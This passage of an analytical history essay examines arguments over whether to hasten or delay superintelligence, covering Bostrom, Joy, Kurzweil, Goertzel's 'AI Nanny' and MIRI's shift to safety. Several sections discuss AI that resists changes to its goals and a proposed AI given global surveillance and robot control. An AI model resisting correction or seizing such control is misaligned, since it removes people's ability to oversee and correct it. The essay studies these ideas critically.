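In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom ranked the ways in which humanity might die out suddenly. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, and engineered disease. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no date for this figure. Bostrom kept the danger premise but not Yudkowsky's 2015 deadline, and he left open how likely superintelligence was to arrive before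 advanced nanotechnology.

Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed without a defence. Governments would find the technology hard to regulate, since it needed no rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories. He also drew on a paper by Mark Gubrud, who argued that molecular manufacturing would give rival states stronger reasons to build up their arsenals and to strike first than nuclear weapons had.

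Bostrom worked out a policy for restraining nanotechnology, a subject to which Yudkowsky had given only a few lines. He proposed that if a leading laboratory built a general-purpose assembler before anyone had a defence, governments should limit its uses for a time, monitor them closely, and press every country to join. If persuasion failed, he thought a coalition would have to use force, even against a state that had attacked nobody. This proposal matters for the argument about speed because any policy that makes nanotechnology safer also reduces the need for an AI to arrive before it. The recommendation to get superintelligence early takes up one paragraph of a long paper.

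### Differential technological development

That paragraph is part of a discussion of what governments and researchers can control. Bostrom thought that a ban would probably fail wherever a technology was feasible and had large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. But he thought people might still be able to change how quickly different technologies arrived, and perhaps their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all those that make other technologies less dangerous.

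An invented example shows how this differs from speeding everything up. Suppose that in 2000 researchers are on course to produce replicators in 2020 and a working shield in 2030. Doubling the pace of all research would move those dates to 2010 and 2015. The dangerous gap would shrink from ten years to five, but the replicators would still come first. Closing the gap requires speeding up the shield more than the replicators, or delaying the replicators. In biology, Bostrom wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a country he considered responsible made it.

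The historical record gives this idea some support. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to ban technologies and finds that none worked completely. Bans worked best where a technology needed large, visible facilities or where few people wanted it, as with human cloning. They worked badly where it was cheap, portable and in demand, as with encryption software. But the order in which technologies arrived often seems to have been a matter of chance. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the opposite order might have spared the Americas their great epidemics. He traces the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, though Bostrom had already named and defined it in his 2002 paper.

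The principle is harder to put into practice. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point out that people must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. Superintelligence raises a further difficulty because it is both a dangerous technology and a protective one. The principle alone does not settle whether to speed it up or slow it down, so Bostrom needed a separate argument.

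### The asymmetry

Bostrom reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. Once it existed, it would help with many other dangers, including those of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology, if it came first, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence", so he thought superintelligence should come first.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and would greatly speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. If a shield needed ten more years of human research after the first replicators, for example, an AI that worked a hundred times faster would need about five weeks. But the same AI could design the replicators sooner. The shorter gap protects people only if whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, keeps the replicators from spreading during those weeks.

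He allowed one main exception. Some people thought it safer to reach superintelligence by uploading a human mind, and since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, for them it might be better to develop nanotechnology first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he described how uploading could lead to disaster too. A single uploaded person might improve their own mind, become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were, and stop others from following.

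### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom (2003) made the case most fully a year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether people should delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence. The benefits he named were an end to disease, poverty and ageing. The risks included a superintelligence that serves only its makers, and one to which well-meaning programmers have given the wrong goal. His example of a wrong goal was an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A less obvious risk was a future that people would now call desirable but in which they had permanently lost something essential.

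He then argued that if superintelligence came first, humanity would face its risks but might avoid those of nanotechnology and many others. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would face the risks of nanotechnology and then, if it survived, those of superintelligence as well. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk.

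That claim depends on several conditions. Superintelligence must be feasible, and if it is, someone must be likely to build it eventually. Its makers must make friendliness its top goal, and some of its goodwill must extend to all humans and probably to many other creatures. It must also be powerful enough to protect people. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and he expected it to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

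These conditions partly answer Xiaoguang Li, who had warned on the extropian list that an indifferent Power might simply leave. An AI whose top goal is friendliness has a reason to stay and to remain friendly. As Bostrom put it, a friend who tried to become someone who wanted to hurt you would not be your friend. An AI that judges every option by its present goal will normally refuse to change that goal, because the change would make the goal harder to achieve.

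A superintelligence with a bad goal, such as the paperclip maker, would also resist any attempt to change that goal, and Bostrom thought the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. Nobody could then count on correcting a mistake after the launch. Nearly everything would depend on work finished beforehand, so extra years of preparation would probably have some value.

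"With great care, as soon as possible" can therefore mean two things. It may mean that people should launch as soon as they have taken great care, however long that takes, which almost anyone who worries about AI could accept. Or it may mean that they should hurry and be careful along the way. Bostrom did not say how many years of delay a given improvement in safety would be worth, so the sentence does not help anyone who has to choose between speed and safety. A philosophy journal reprinted the paper as Bostrom (2006), and Susan Schneider's anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* included it as Bostrom (2009). The slightly revised version on his website has the same last line.

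### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying space settlement. Stars are now giving off energy that could support vast numbers of people if humanity had already settled space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10^13 stars. Advanced nanotechnology might use the energy of each star to perform 10^42 computer operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, each star could run 10^25 minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38.

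If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay means losing 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second. For readers who might doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. That gives 10^23 people, and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put preventing extinction ahead of speed, because extinction would lose all future lives and a delay would lose only the earliest ones. Speed still matters a great deal on this view, since bringing space settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity.

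If a successful civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same amount of good in each, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that good, about as much as lowering the chance of survival by one percentage point. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If humanity's chances are poor to begin with, the same reduction would justify a longer delay. Raising them from 50% to 51%, for example, would justify nearly twenty million years. The number of people around each star doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally.

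The formula from the first section needs only one more term. If the future ends in year L and each year after a successful arrival is equally valuable, the quantity to maximise is S(T) × (L - T), and sooner is better when

λ + 1/(L - T) > -a'(T) / (1 - a(T)).

The new term, 1/(L - T), is the share of the future that a year of delay uses up. If L is a billion years, that share is about one part in a billion. The background risk of 0.2% a year in the earlier example is two million times larger. Getting cures, wealth and new worlds a year sooner hardly affects the result unless it also changes the risk. A policy that brought superintelligence forward by ten years but raised existential risk by one in a million would lose roughly a hundred times as much as it gained.

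On this value premise, only a net reduction in risk can justify haste. Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk, and later writers took up that half of the paper. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the value lost by never settling space, whereas Bostrom's subtitle referred to the value lost through delay.

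The result depends on giving distant lives full weight. Discounting the future by 1% a year replaces the tiny new term with 1%. In the first section's example, this raises the yearly loss from waiting from 0.2% to 1.2%, just under the 1.25% gained by waiting. At a 2% discount, the loss exceeds the gain, so haste is better. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting.

A person-affecting view also makes speed important again. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each of them, a huge disaster but one comparable with poverty and disease. If there is some chance that advanced technology will keep them alive to enjoy it, they have a strong reason to want that technology before they die of old age, and must weigh this against the risk that haste will kill everyone. Bostrom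 did not settle how to balance the two in 2003, and returned to the question in his 2026 paper.

### Does the asymmetry hold?

Since early benefits count for so little, the case for speed in these papers rests on the comparison of sequences. Let s be the risk from superintelligence if it comes first, and s′ the risk if it comes after nanotechnology. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology if people face it alone, and m the risk that remains if a friendly superintelligence is there to help. The chances of surviving both are

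superintelligence first: (1 - s) × (1 - m)

nanotechnology first: (1 - n) × (1 - s′).

If s and s′ are equal, they cancel, and superintelligence should come first whenever m is smaller than n, however safe or dangerous AI is. This gives the argument much of its appeal, since someone who expects AI to be dangerous can accept it as readily as an optimist.

The two risks may not be equal, though. Bostrom wrote that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. That is probably true of the nanomachines themselves, but if nanotechnology comes first, superintelligence arrives later, and researchers have had more time to learn how to control it. The table shows how much safety work would have to reduce the risk to reverse his conclusion, using invented values of 30% for s and 1% for m.

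| Risk from nanotechnology alone (n) | Survival, superintelligence first | Survival, nanotechnology first, if s′ is still 30% | Nanotechnology first is better if s′ falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 66.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 69% | 56% | 13% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% | No reduction is enough |

If safety work lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, the risk would fall to 27% in three years and to 13% in about seventeen. If nanotechnology is as likely as not to kill everyone, no amount of AI safety work could make up for facing nanotechnology first. The extropians expected something like that level of danger. If the chance is only 5%, a few years of useful safety work are enough to overturn the argument for developing superintelligence first.

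Bostrom's texts do not answer the objection directly. If people must face a danger "no matter what", it follows that the danger will come, but not how large it will be. The same limit applies to the completion conjecture, a later claim of Bostrom's that Sandberg discusses. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless research effectively stops. This may well be correct, but people still have a reason to prepare for a danger they cannot avoid.

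Other passages suggest that Bostrom expected time to help. In a 1998 message to the extropian list, he hoped people would think a little more about what could go wrong before they built a superintelligence, so that they would know how to survive it. In 2002 he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and he thought a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on those risks. A field that new should have had a lot of easy progress ahead of it.

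Bostrom could reply that calendar time is a poor measure of safety work, since a well-funded decade might achieve more than a neglected half-century. People could also apply differential technological development within AI, by speeding up research on control relative to capability, which would reduce s while keeping the preferred order. Nanotechnology might even make s′ larger than s. In his 2003 ethics paper, Bostrom expects it to produce very powerful computers, among other things, and these might let careless groups build AI by brute force. In that case the asymmetry would be stronger than he claimed.

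McAleese instead favors delaying AI, at least for a while. AI is probably the most dangerous single step, so another year of delay might reduce the total risk even if nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. But McAleese expects alignment research to bring diminishing returns, and accepts that at some point another year of it would reduce risk by less than the added chance of somebody building self-replicating machines would increase it. McAleese therefore doesn't think the delay should last for centuries.

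The order that Bostrom defended also doesn't by itself justify the speed he recommended. If nanotechnology were a hundred years away, people could spend ninety-nine years on safety and still build superintelligence first. "As soon as possible" follows only if nanotechnology might arrive at any time, or if other dangers are pressing. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that nanotechnology arrives, and a 20% chance that it then destroys humanity. Waiting a year reduces humanity's prospects by about 1%, which is still less than the 1.25% gained by waiting in the first section's example. If the yearly chance of its arrival is 10%, the loss is 2%, and hurrying is better. So getting from the preferred order to a reason for hurrying requires the deadline that Bostrom left out of the danger premise.

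More recent forecasts put nanotechnology further off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) places it late in a burst of progress driven by AI, and argues that preparing for it now has limited value. If that is right, superintelligence will probably come first without anyone hurrying it. The paper's goals still include getting helpful superintelligence earlier and making it widely available, as long as wider access does not increase other catastrophic risks.

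## Joy, Kurzweil and Goertzel on giving up or defending against dangerous technology, 2000–2015

Bostrom wrote mainly for philosophers and people who already followed the extropian debates. A much larger public had read about the same dangers two years before his paper, when Bill Joy published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* (Joy, 2000). Joy asked scientists to give up some kinds of research altogether. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, since he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

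Joy's worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined him after a technology conference and argued that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which described a future of near immortality. Joy felt sure that the book understated the dangers.

### Joy's proposal

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines more capable than people. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, nanomachine or robot could copy itself and quickly get out of control. He gave grey goo as an example. He thought molecular assemblers were likely within twenty years and intelligent robots possible by 2030.

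These technologies would need no rare materials or large factories, as Bostrom later said of nanotechnology. An individual or small group with the right knowledge might do what only states had done before. Because companies were developing them for profit, governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories the way they had with the atomic bomb.

Up to this point Joy agreed with the extropians, though the estimates he cited were much less gloomy than Yudkowsky's. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. But Joy also counted intelligent machines among the threats, and he did not believe any dangerous technology would rescue people from the others. He thought a nanotechnological shield like the one Drexler had proposed might malfunction and attack the biosphere, as an immune system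 sometimes attacks the body. Shields against germs and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.

Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to prevent it. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors would check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would adopt a strict code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it.

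The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. A country also loses very little by giving up germ warfare, but would lose medicines and crops by giving up genetic engineering. Joy admitted that inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work.

In Joy's account, the physicists at Los Alamos hurried to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler might get it first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy put this down mostly to momentum. Anyone who proposes racing towards one dangerous technology to escape another has to consider that this race may also continue after the reason for it has gone.

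### Kurzweil's answer

Within weeks, the extropian Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's thinking about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. That October, Kurzweil argued in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. He developed the case at length in 2005.

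Kurzweil (2005) argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that a broad ban would have no single project to shut down. He regarded nanotechnology as the end point of a trend towards smaller parts in electronics, medicine, energy and many other fields. Researchers would reach it through hundreds of small steps, each harmless and most of them profitable. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all, and even that would probably fail because some of the work would go underground. Responsible scientists would then lack the tools to build defences, while people willing to break the law would keep working on weapons.

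This is a good argument against banning a whole field, but it has less force against narrow bans, and Kurzweil accepted several narrow bans. He supported a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but made exceptions for a defensive system and for space probes. He also liked the "broadcast architecture" design, in which each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so operators can stop the copying by withholding them. Kurzweil conceded that a determined attacker could defeat such safeguards, which work best against accidents. He and Joy therefore disagreed mostly about how much to give up.

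Kurzweil wanted defences against deliberate attacks to stay at least a step ahead of the weapons, or no more than a quick step behind. In a lecture at a Vermont workshop in July 2005, Kurzweil (2006) described the attack that worried him most. Replicators would first spread unnoticed through the living world, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. At a signal, they would all begin copying themselves where they were. A thousand trillion is about 2^50, so after about fifty doublings they would have consumed all living matter. If each doubling took a hundred seconds, people would have less than an hour and a half to respond. A defence would work only if it was already in place, so he proposed a "nanotechnology immune system" of protective machines spread through the environment.

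Joy warned that such a system could attack the biosphere. Kurzweil answered that people also risk autoimmune disease, yet would not survive more than a few weeks without an immune system. But there is only one biosphere, whereas an autoimmune disease kills one person at a time, and evolution has had billions of bodies on which to correct its mistakes.

Kurzweil's main evidence that defenders can keep up came from computer viruses. Programmers in an almost unregulated industry had contained them well enough that the damage was small compared with the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond far more seriously to a replicator that could kill. But programmers usually write a fix after a virus has done some harm, and Kurzweil also said that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks. The record therefore supports his optimism only for attacks that people can survive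 and learn from.

### Faster AI or faster defences?

In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil wrote that nanotechnology would provide a completely effective defence against biological viruses, and that "strong AI", his name for AI at the human level and beyond, would do the same against self-replicating nanotechnology. Asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, he replied that it would have to be a more intelligent AI. His imaginary questioner compared this to the story in which the world rests on an endless stack of turtles.

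Kurzweil's version of the rescue premise is a very strong claim, and he gave little reason to believe it. By his own account, each protective technology is more dangerous than the threat it removes, and nothing is certain to protect against the last of them, AI. He hoped that AI would absorb human values because it would develop gradually in an open market and merge with people's bodies and brains, but he admitted that this was vague. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard praised the book but made the same complaint, that it described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but didn't deal adequately with those from AI.

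Kurzweil asked for tens of billions of dollars a year for defensive technology, with most of it going at first to antiviral medicine. He also wanted quicker approval of new treatments and random blood tests to catch unknown germs early. For nanotechnology and AI, he recommended research on defences that would grow as the technologies came closer. He did not conclude that people should build strong AI sooner, even if it would be a complete defence against replicators.

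He also expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, machines to match human intelligence by the end of that decade, and the Singularity to come in 2045. He thought the overall pace of computing was nearly impossible to disturb, and wrote that the wars and upheavals of the twentieth century had made no difference to the underlying trend. If that is true, nobody can bring AI forward and the order premise fails. That leaves a case against stopping and for speeding up defences, which resembles Bostrom's differential technological development and the "defensive acceleration" that others proposed in 2023.

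But Kurzweil was inconsistent about this. He complained that regulators delayed new medicines by five to ten years and that activists had held back a vitamin-enriched rice by at least five. If people can delay a medicine or a crop, they can presumably also change when other technologies arrive. A reader who combined that with his claim about strong AI could reasonably want AI before replicators, the reverse of the order Kurzweil expected. But they would have to accept a danger that Kurzweil considered greater than nanotechnology.

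### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had also taken part in the extropian debates, thought that neither Joy nor Kurzweil had explained who would enforce their proposals. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought Kurzweil's narrower bans would need regulators much quicker and better informed than any that existed. Yudkowsky's proposal, a vastly superhuman AI that would remain friendly however much it rewrote itself, seemed to him far beyond the science of the time.

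Goertzel suggested building something less ambitious first. An "AI Nanny" would protect people from their own technology for a while and then step aside, as a nanny does when children grow up. In outline, it would have:

- general intelligence above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and in physical places
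- control of a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings
- explicit goals, and a design that makes it choose whatever actions it calculates will best achieve them
- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
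- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary necessities
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its work
- a strong inhibition against actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel called the Nanny's intelligence "mildly superhuman", but if it were as far above people as people are above apes, people would have no hope of supervising it. His proposal limits how fast the Nanny may improve itself and how long it may rule, but would give it more power over everyone else than any government has ever had.

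Goertzel rested his case for an AI Nanny on five premises. The first is that nobody can halt the advance of technology. The second and third are that, as technology advances, people need less skill and money to do great damage, and it becomes harder to watch for those who might. The fourth is that building a Nanny is much easier than building an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth, a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable, which is why the Nanny has to give up power. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, acknowledged that such a system might also be designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

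Under Goertzel's plan, people would build an AI well short of full superintelligence, perhaps within a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project, and use it to delay superintelligence for up to two centuries. Goertzel kept the danger premise, and he kept the rescue premise for the more limited AI. He dropped the arrival premise for superintelligence, since the purpose of the delay is to learn how to make its arrival safer.

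The arithmetic in the first section also applies to this plan. Suppose that building a full superintelligence now carries a 40% risk, that 200 years of protected research would cut this to 5% (both numbers are invented), and that people could build the Nanny or the superintelligence at the same date. If the Nanny removed every other danger, it would be the better choice as long as its own chance of going disastrously wrong was below about 37%. If a background risk of 0.1% a year remained, it would add up to about 18% over the 200 years, and the Nanny's own risk would have to be below about 23%. If the Nanny were as dangerous as the superintelligence, the plan would be worse than building the superintelligence now in both cases, because people would run the same risk at the start and a further one at the end.

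### Is a Nanny any easier to make safe?

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute suggested that programming a safe Nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Friendly AI is the older name for an AI reliably designed to be good for people.

Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that keeps redesigning itself. He found this wholly implausible, because a self-redesigning AI has to preserve its goals through changes its makers cannot foresee, while the Nanny would hardly change. He also saw no reason for the Nanny to become greedy or domineering, since he regarded those traits as human failings rather than general features of intelligence.

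His reply deals with goals that drift, but the makers also have to choose the right goals. The Nanny must predict how people would judge plans they have never heard of, so that it can avoid those most people would oppose. It must also decide which technologies are dangerous enough to block, and it could easily include a tool for correcting the Nanny. Goertzel called specifying goals a tough problem without a perfect solution. He replied only "Oops" to the suggestion that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch.

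Goertzel granted that the difficulty would depend on how people built the AI. He expected success to come from systems with clearly written goals, such as his open-source project OpenCog, and he thought that control might be harder in a system modelled on the brain whose workings its designers barely understood. The powerful AI systems of the 2020s are closer to the second kind, because their behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of data. Their developers cannot type in a list of inhibitions and duties and expect the system to obey it. This makes the objection by Muehlhauser and Salamon more serious than it appeared in 2011.

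When critics said that watching the whole world would be too difficult, Goertzel answered that surveillance was spreading anyway, for ordinary reasons. That may be right, but it does not show that people should give a single system control of it. He agreed with those who called the idea odious, but replied that government is odious too, and necessary. Installing the Nanny would require either close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one group seizing power. Kurzweil had rejected broad relinquishment because it would require a totalitarian state, and the same objection applies to the Nanny unless it treats people much better than such states have.

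Goertzel also worried that its developers might hide an override that made it obey only them. He thought an open, international and democratic project would reduce that danger. But he added that rivals who suspected an override might torture the developers to get the password.

One reader of the article doubted that there would be time for any of this. The reader wrote that several groups might reach human-level AI at about the same time, and that the Nanny would not necessarily be the strongest. This challenges the order premise, because a protector that arrives second may have to fight the system it was supposed to prevent.

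### How dangerous is AI itself?

Goertzel was less afraid of AI than the people around Yudkowsky were. In 2010 he published an essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review of books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, where he broke the idea into three claims: many possible minds would be far more powerful than people and indifferent to them; the AIs that people actually build, or their descendants, will be like that; and indifferent AIs will do terrible things to humanity.

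Goertzel accepted the first claim. He thought nobody could know whether the third was true, since a sufficiently advanced AI might go somewhere else and leave people alone. He mostly criticized the second. People at the institute often said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel answered that the AI would not be picked at random, because engineers would design it, teach it and live alongside it. He thought the institute's arguments showed that disaster was possible, but that its people talked as if they had shown it was likely.

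This is a fair criticism of the argument from random minds, but a mind that is far from random can still have the wrong goals if its makers taught it something slightly different from what they meant. In the same review, Goertzel said he tended to agree that an AI that starts with friendly goals and can freely modify itself will probably stop pursuing them. He disagreed mainly about whether people would then die. His confidence therefore depended on the AI's new goals allowing people to survive, and he had no better evidence for this than his opponents had for the opposite.

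Goertzel also thought Bostrom had played down the other dangers. In his view, it was taking fewer people and less training to do more harm, and nobody knew whether defences against engineered germs would keep up. He judged the chance of AI killing everyone to be "not that high" and the chance of AI saving people from terrorists with other advanced weapons to be "pretty high". He gave no numbers and admitted that such estimates were tricky to debate.

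The best time to build AI depends less on the level of AI risk than on how quickly waiting reduces it, but a low level limits how much waiting can help. If the transition risk is 2%, safety work can reduce it by at most two percentage points. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, ten years of delay would add as much risk as eliminating the AI risk would remove. If the transition risk is 40%, a much longer delay could still reduce the total risk. So Goertzel's optimism did support building AI earlier, provided he was also right about the other threats.

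The review attacked the idea that only a small, exceptionally rational group could be trusted to build Friendly AI. Goertzel preferred open-source development, which would draw on many people's insight, though he acknowledged that somebody could copy the code and build killer robots with it. He still defended the Nanny. He conceded that it would be "a kind of 'police state'" but hoped that compassion and material abundance would make it unlike earlier police states. His distrust of small groups with great power is in tension with a plan to give one machine control of the world.

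### Books, hearings and conferences

By then the discussion had spread well beyond the mailing lists. Markoff (2000) reported on Joy's essay the day the magazine went on sale, presenting Joy as "an unlikely prophet" breaking ranks with an optimistic industry. Joy also raised the subject at events of the Aspen Institute, which brings together people from politics and business. In April 2003 Kurzweil testified to the US House of Representatives' science committee, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology research. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that people had a moral duty to keep pursuing knowledge because so much suffering remained in the world.

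*The Singularity Is Near* reached a far wider audience than the extropian list. Amazon named it one of the best science books of 2005, and the *New York Times* praised its scope. Kurzweil repeated the argument about AI as a defence in a 2006 essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, which opened a collection on molecular manufacturing that anyone could reprint for free. These works made the dangers and the hope of a technological defence widely known, but they left out the deadlines that had made Yudkowsky want to hurry.

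The enthusiasts and their critics met at conferences. At the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, the sociologist James Hughes called for governments and security firms to develop ways to detect and counter dangerous machine minds, according to a summary published by the think tank IEET. In 2012 Goertzel and Bostrom organised a meeting at Oxford on the effects of advanced AI. In 2015 Goertzel observed that ideas once confined to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, had "hit the big time". He meant the idea that a few brilliant people should work out how to make AI safe before anyone else built it.

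## How the Singularity Institute turned from speed to safety, 2000–2025

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 with his supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders expected their AI to pass human ability between 2005 and 2020. Yudkowsky had preferred 2005 in his plan, and on the extropian list he had called 2020 realistic.

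The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and by 2023 its leaders were asking governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) explains that its founders were in a hurry to build such AI because they assumed that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to making AI safe around 2003, but it remained in a hurry to build smarter-than-human AI long after it had dropped the assumption about morality.

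### Does intelligence bring morality?

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog posts in 2008, calling his younger self "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001" as if they were other people. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. When somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being good, he thought this was obviously false, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee.

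He also argued that if nothing is really right or wrong and life has no meaning, then no choice matters, so people lose nothing by planning as if life has meaning. He later saw that he had confused a correct moral argument with one that would motivate any mind that understood it. A mind could fully understand why people call an act cruel and still have no tendency to avoid it.

This belief may explain why Yudkowsky put the odds of AI treating people well at about even during the extropian years but later said that he had believed in its "inevitable benevolence". One guess is that he was sure a superintelligence would do the right thing but unsure whether that included keeping people alive.

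In September 2000, Yudkowsky began a short supplement to a paper on AI design, about how to give an AI good goals. By the time he circulated a draft the following April, with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, appeared in June and defined "Friendly AI" as AI that acts to benefit people and not to harm them, and that continues to do so however intelligent it becomes (Yudkowsky, 2001).

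Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not resent its makers or want power just because a person in its position would. He wrote that such traits are intricate products of natural selection, and would no more appear in a program by themselves than pizzas would grow on palm trees. He used this argument mainly to calm the fear that AIs would rebel. But kindness is also a product of natural selection, so the same reasoning implies that an AI will not care about people unless somebody makes it care. Yudkowsky accepted this, and devoted most of the document to how to make an AI care.

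Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its current goals as an imperfect version of what its programmers were trying to convey, rather than follow a list of rules. It would treat the programmers' statements as evidence of what they meant, so it would want to find and correct mistakes, including theirs. Like Bostrom two years later, he thought a friendly AI would not want to become unfriendly. He expected this part of the work to take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the AI.

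### What changed in 2002

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he still saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan, for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", although all this work reads as if he had already dropped the old assumption. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, and each time adjust his reasons for speed without changing the plan much. He gave up the open-source project, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

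The break came in late 2002, when he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a process that steers events towards an outcome without thinking or evolving. He described the result in a post of 25 September 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recognised his mistakes once he had imagined an optimisation process. How well a system searches is separate from what it searches for. For example, improving a chess program's search makes it win more often, but no amount of improvement makes it choose moves for its opponent's enjoyment. Very few of the things a powerful system might search for would leave people alive and well.

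Yudkowsky later decided that his 1997 designs would have killed everyone, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had never really believed failure was possible. He had accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too clever to go wrong. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", so even the best project in the world might not be good enough.

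This does not by itself refute his earlier reasoning. Someone who must choose between a 90% and a 99% chance of death should still take the 90%. But Yudkowsky had compared building an AI at once with waiting for a war, and had left out the option to stop programming and learn more. He no longer believed that the nature of minds fixed a(T), the first section's notation for the risk from AI's arrival.

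### Petersen's defence of the link

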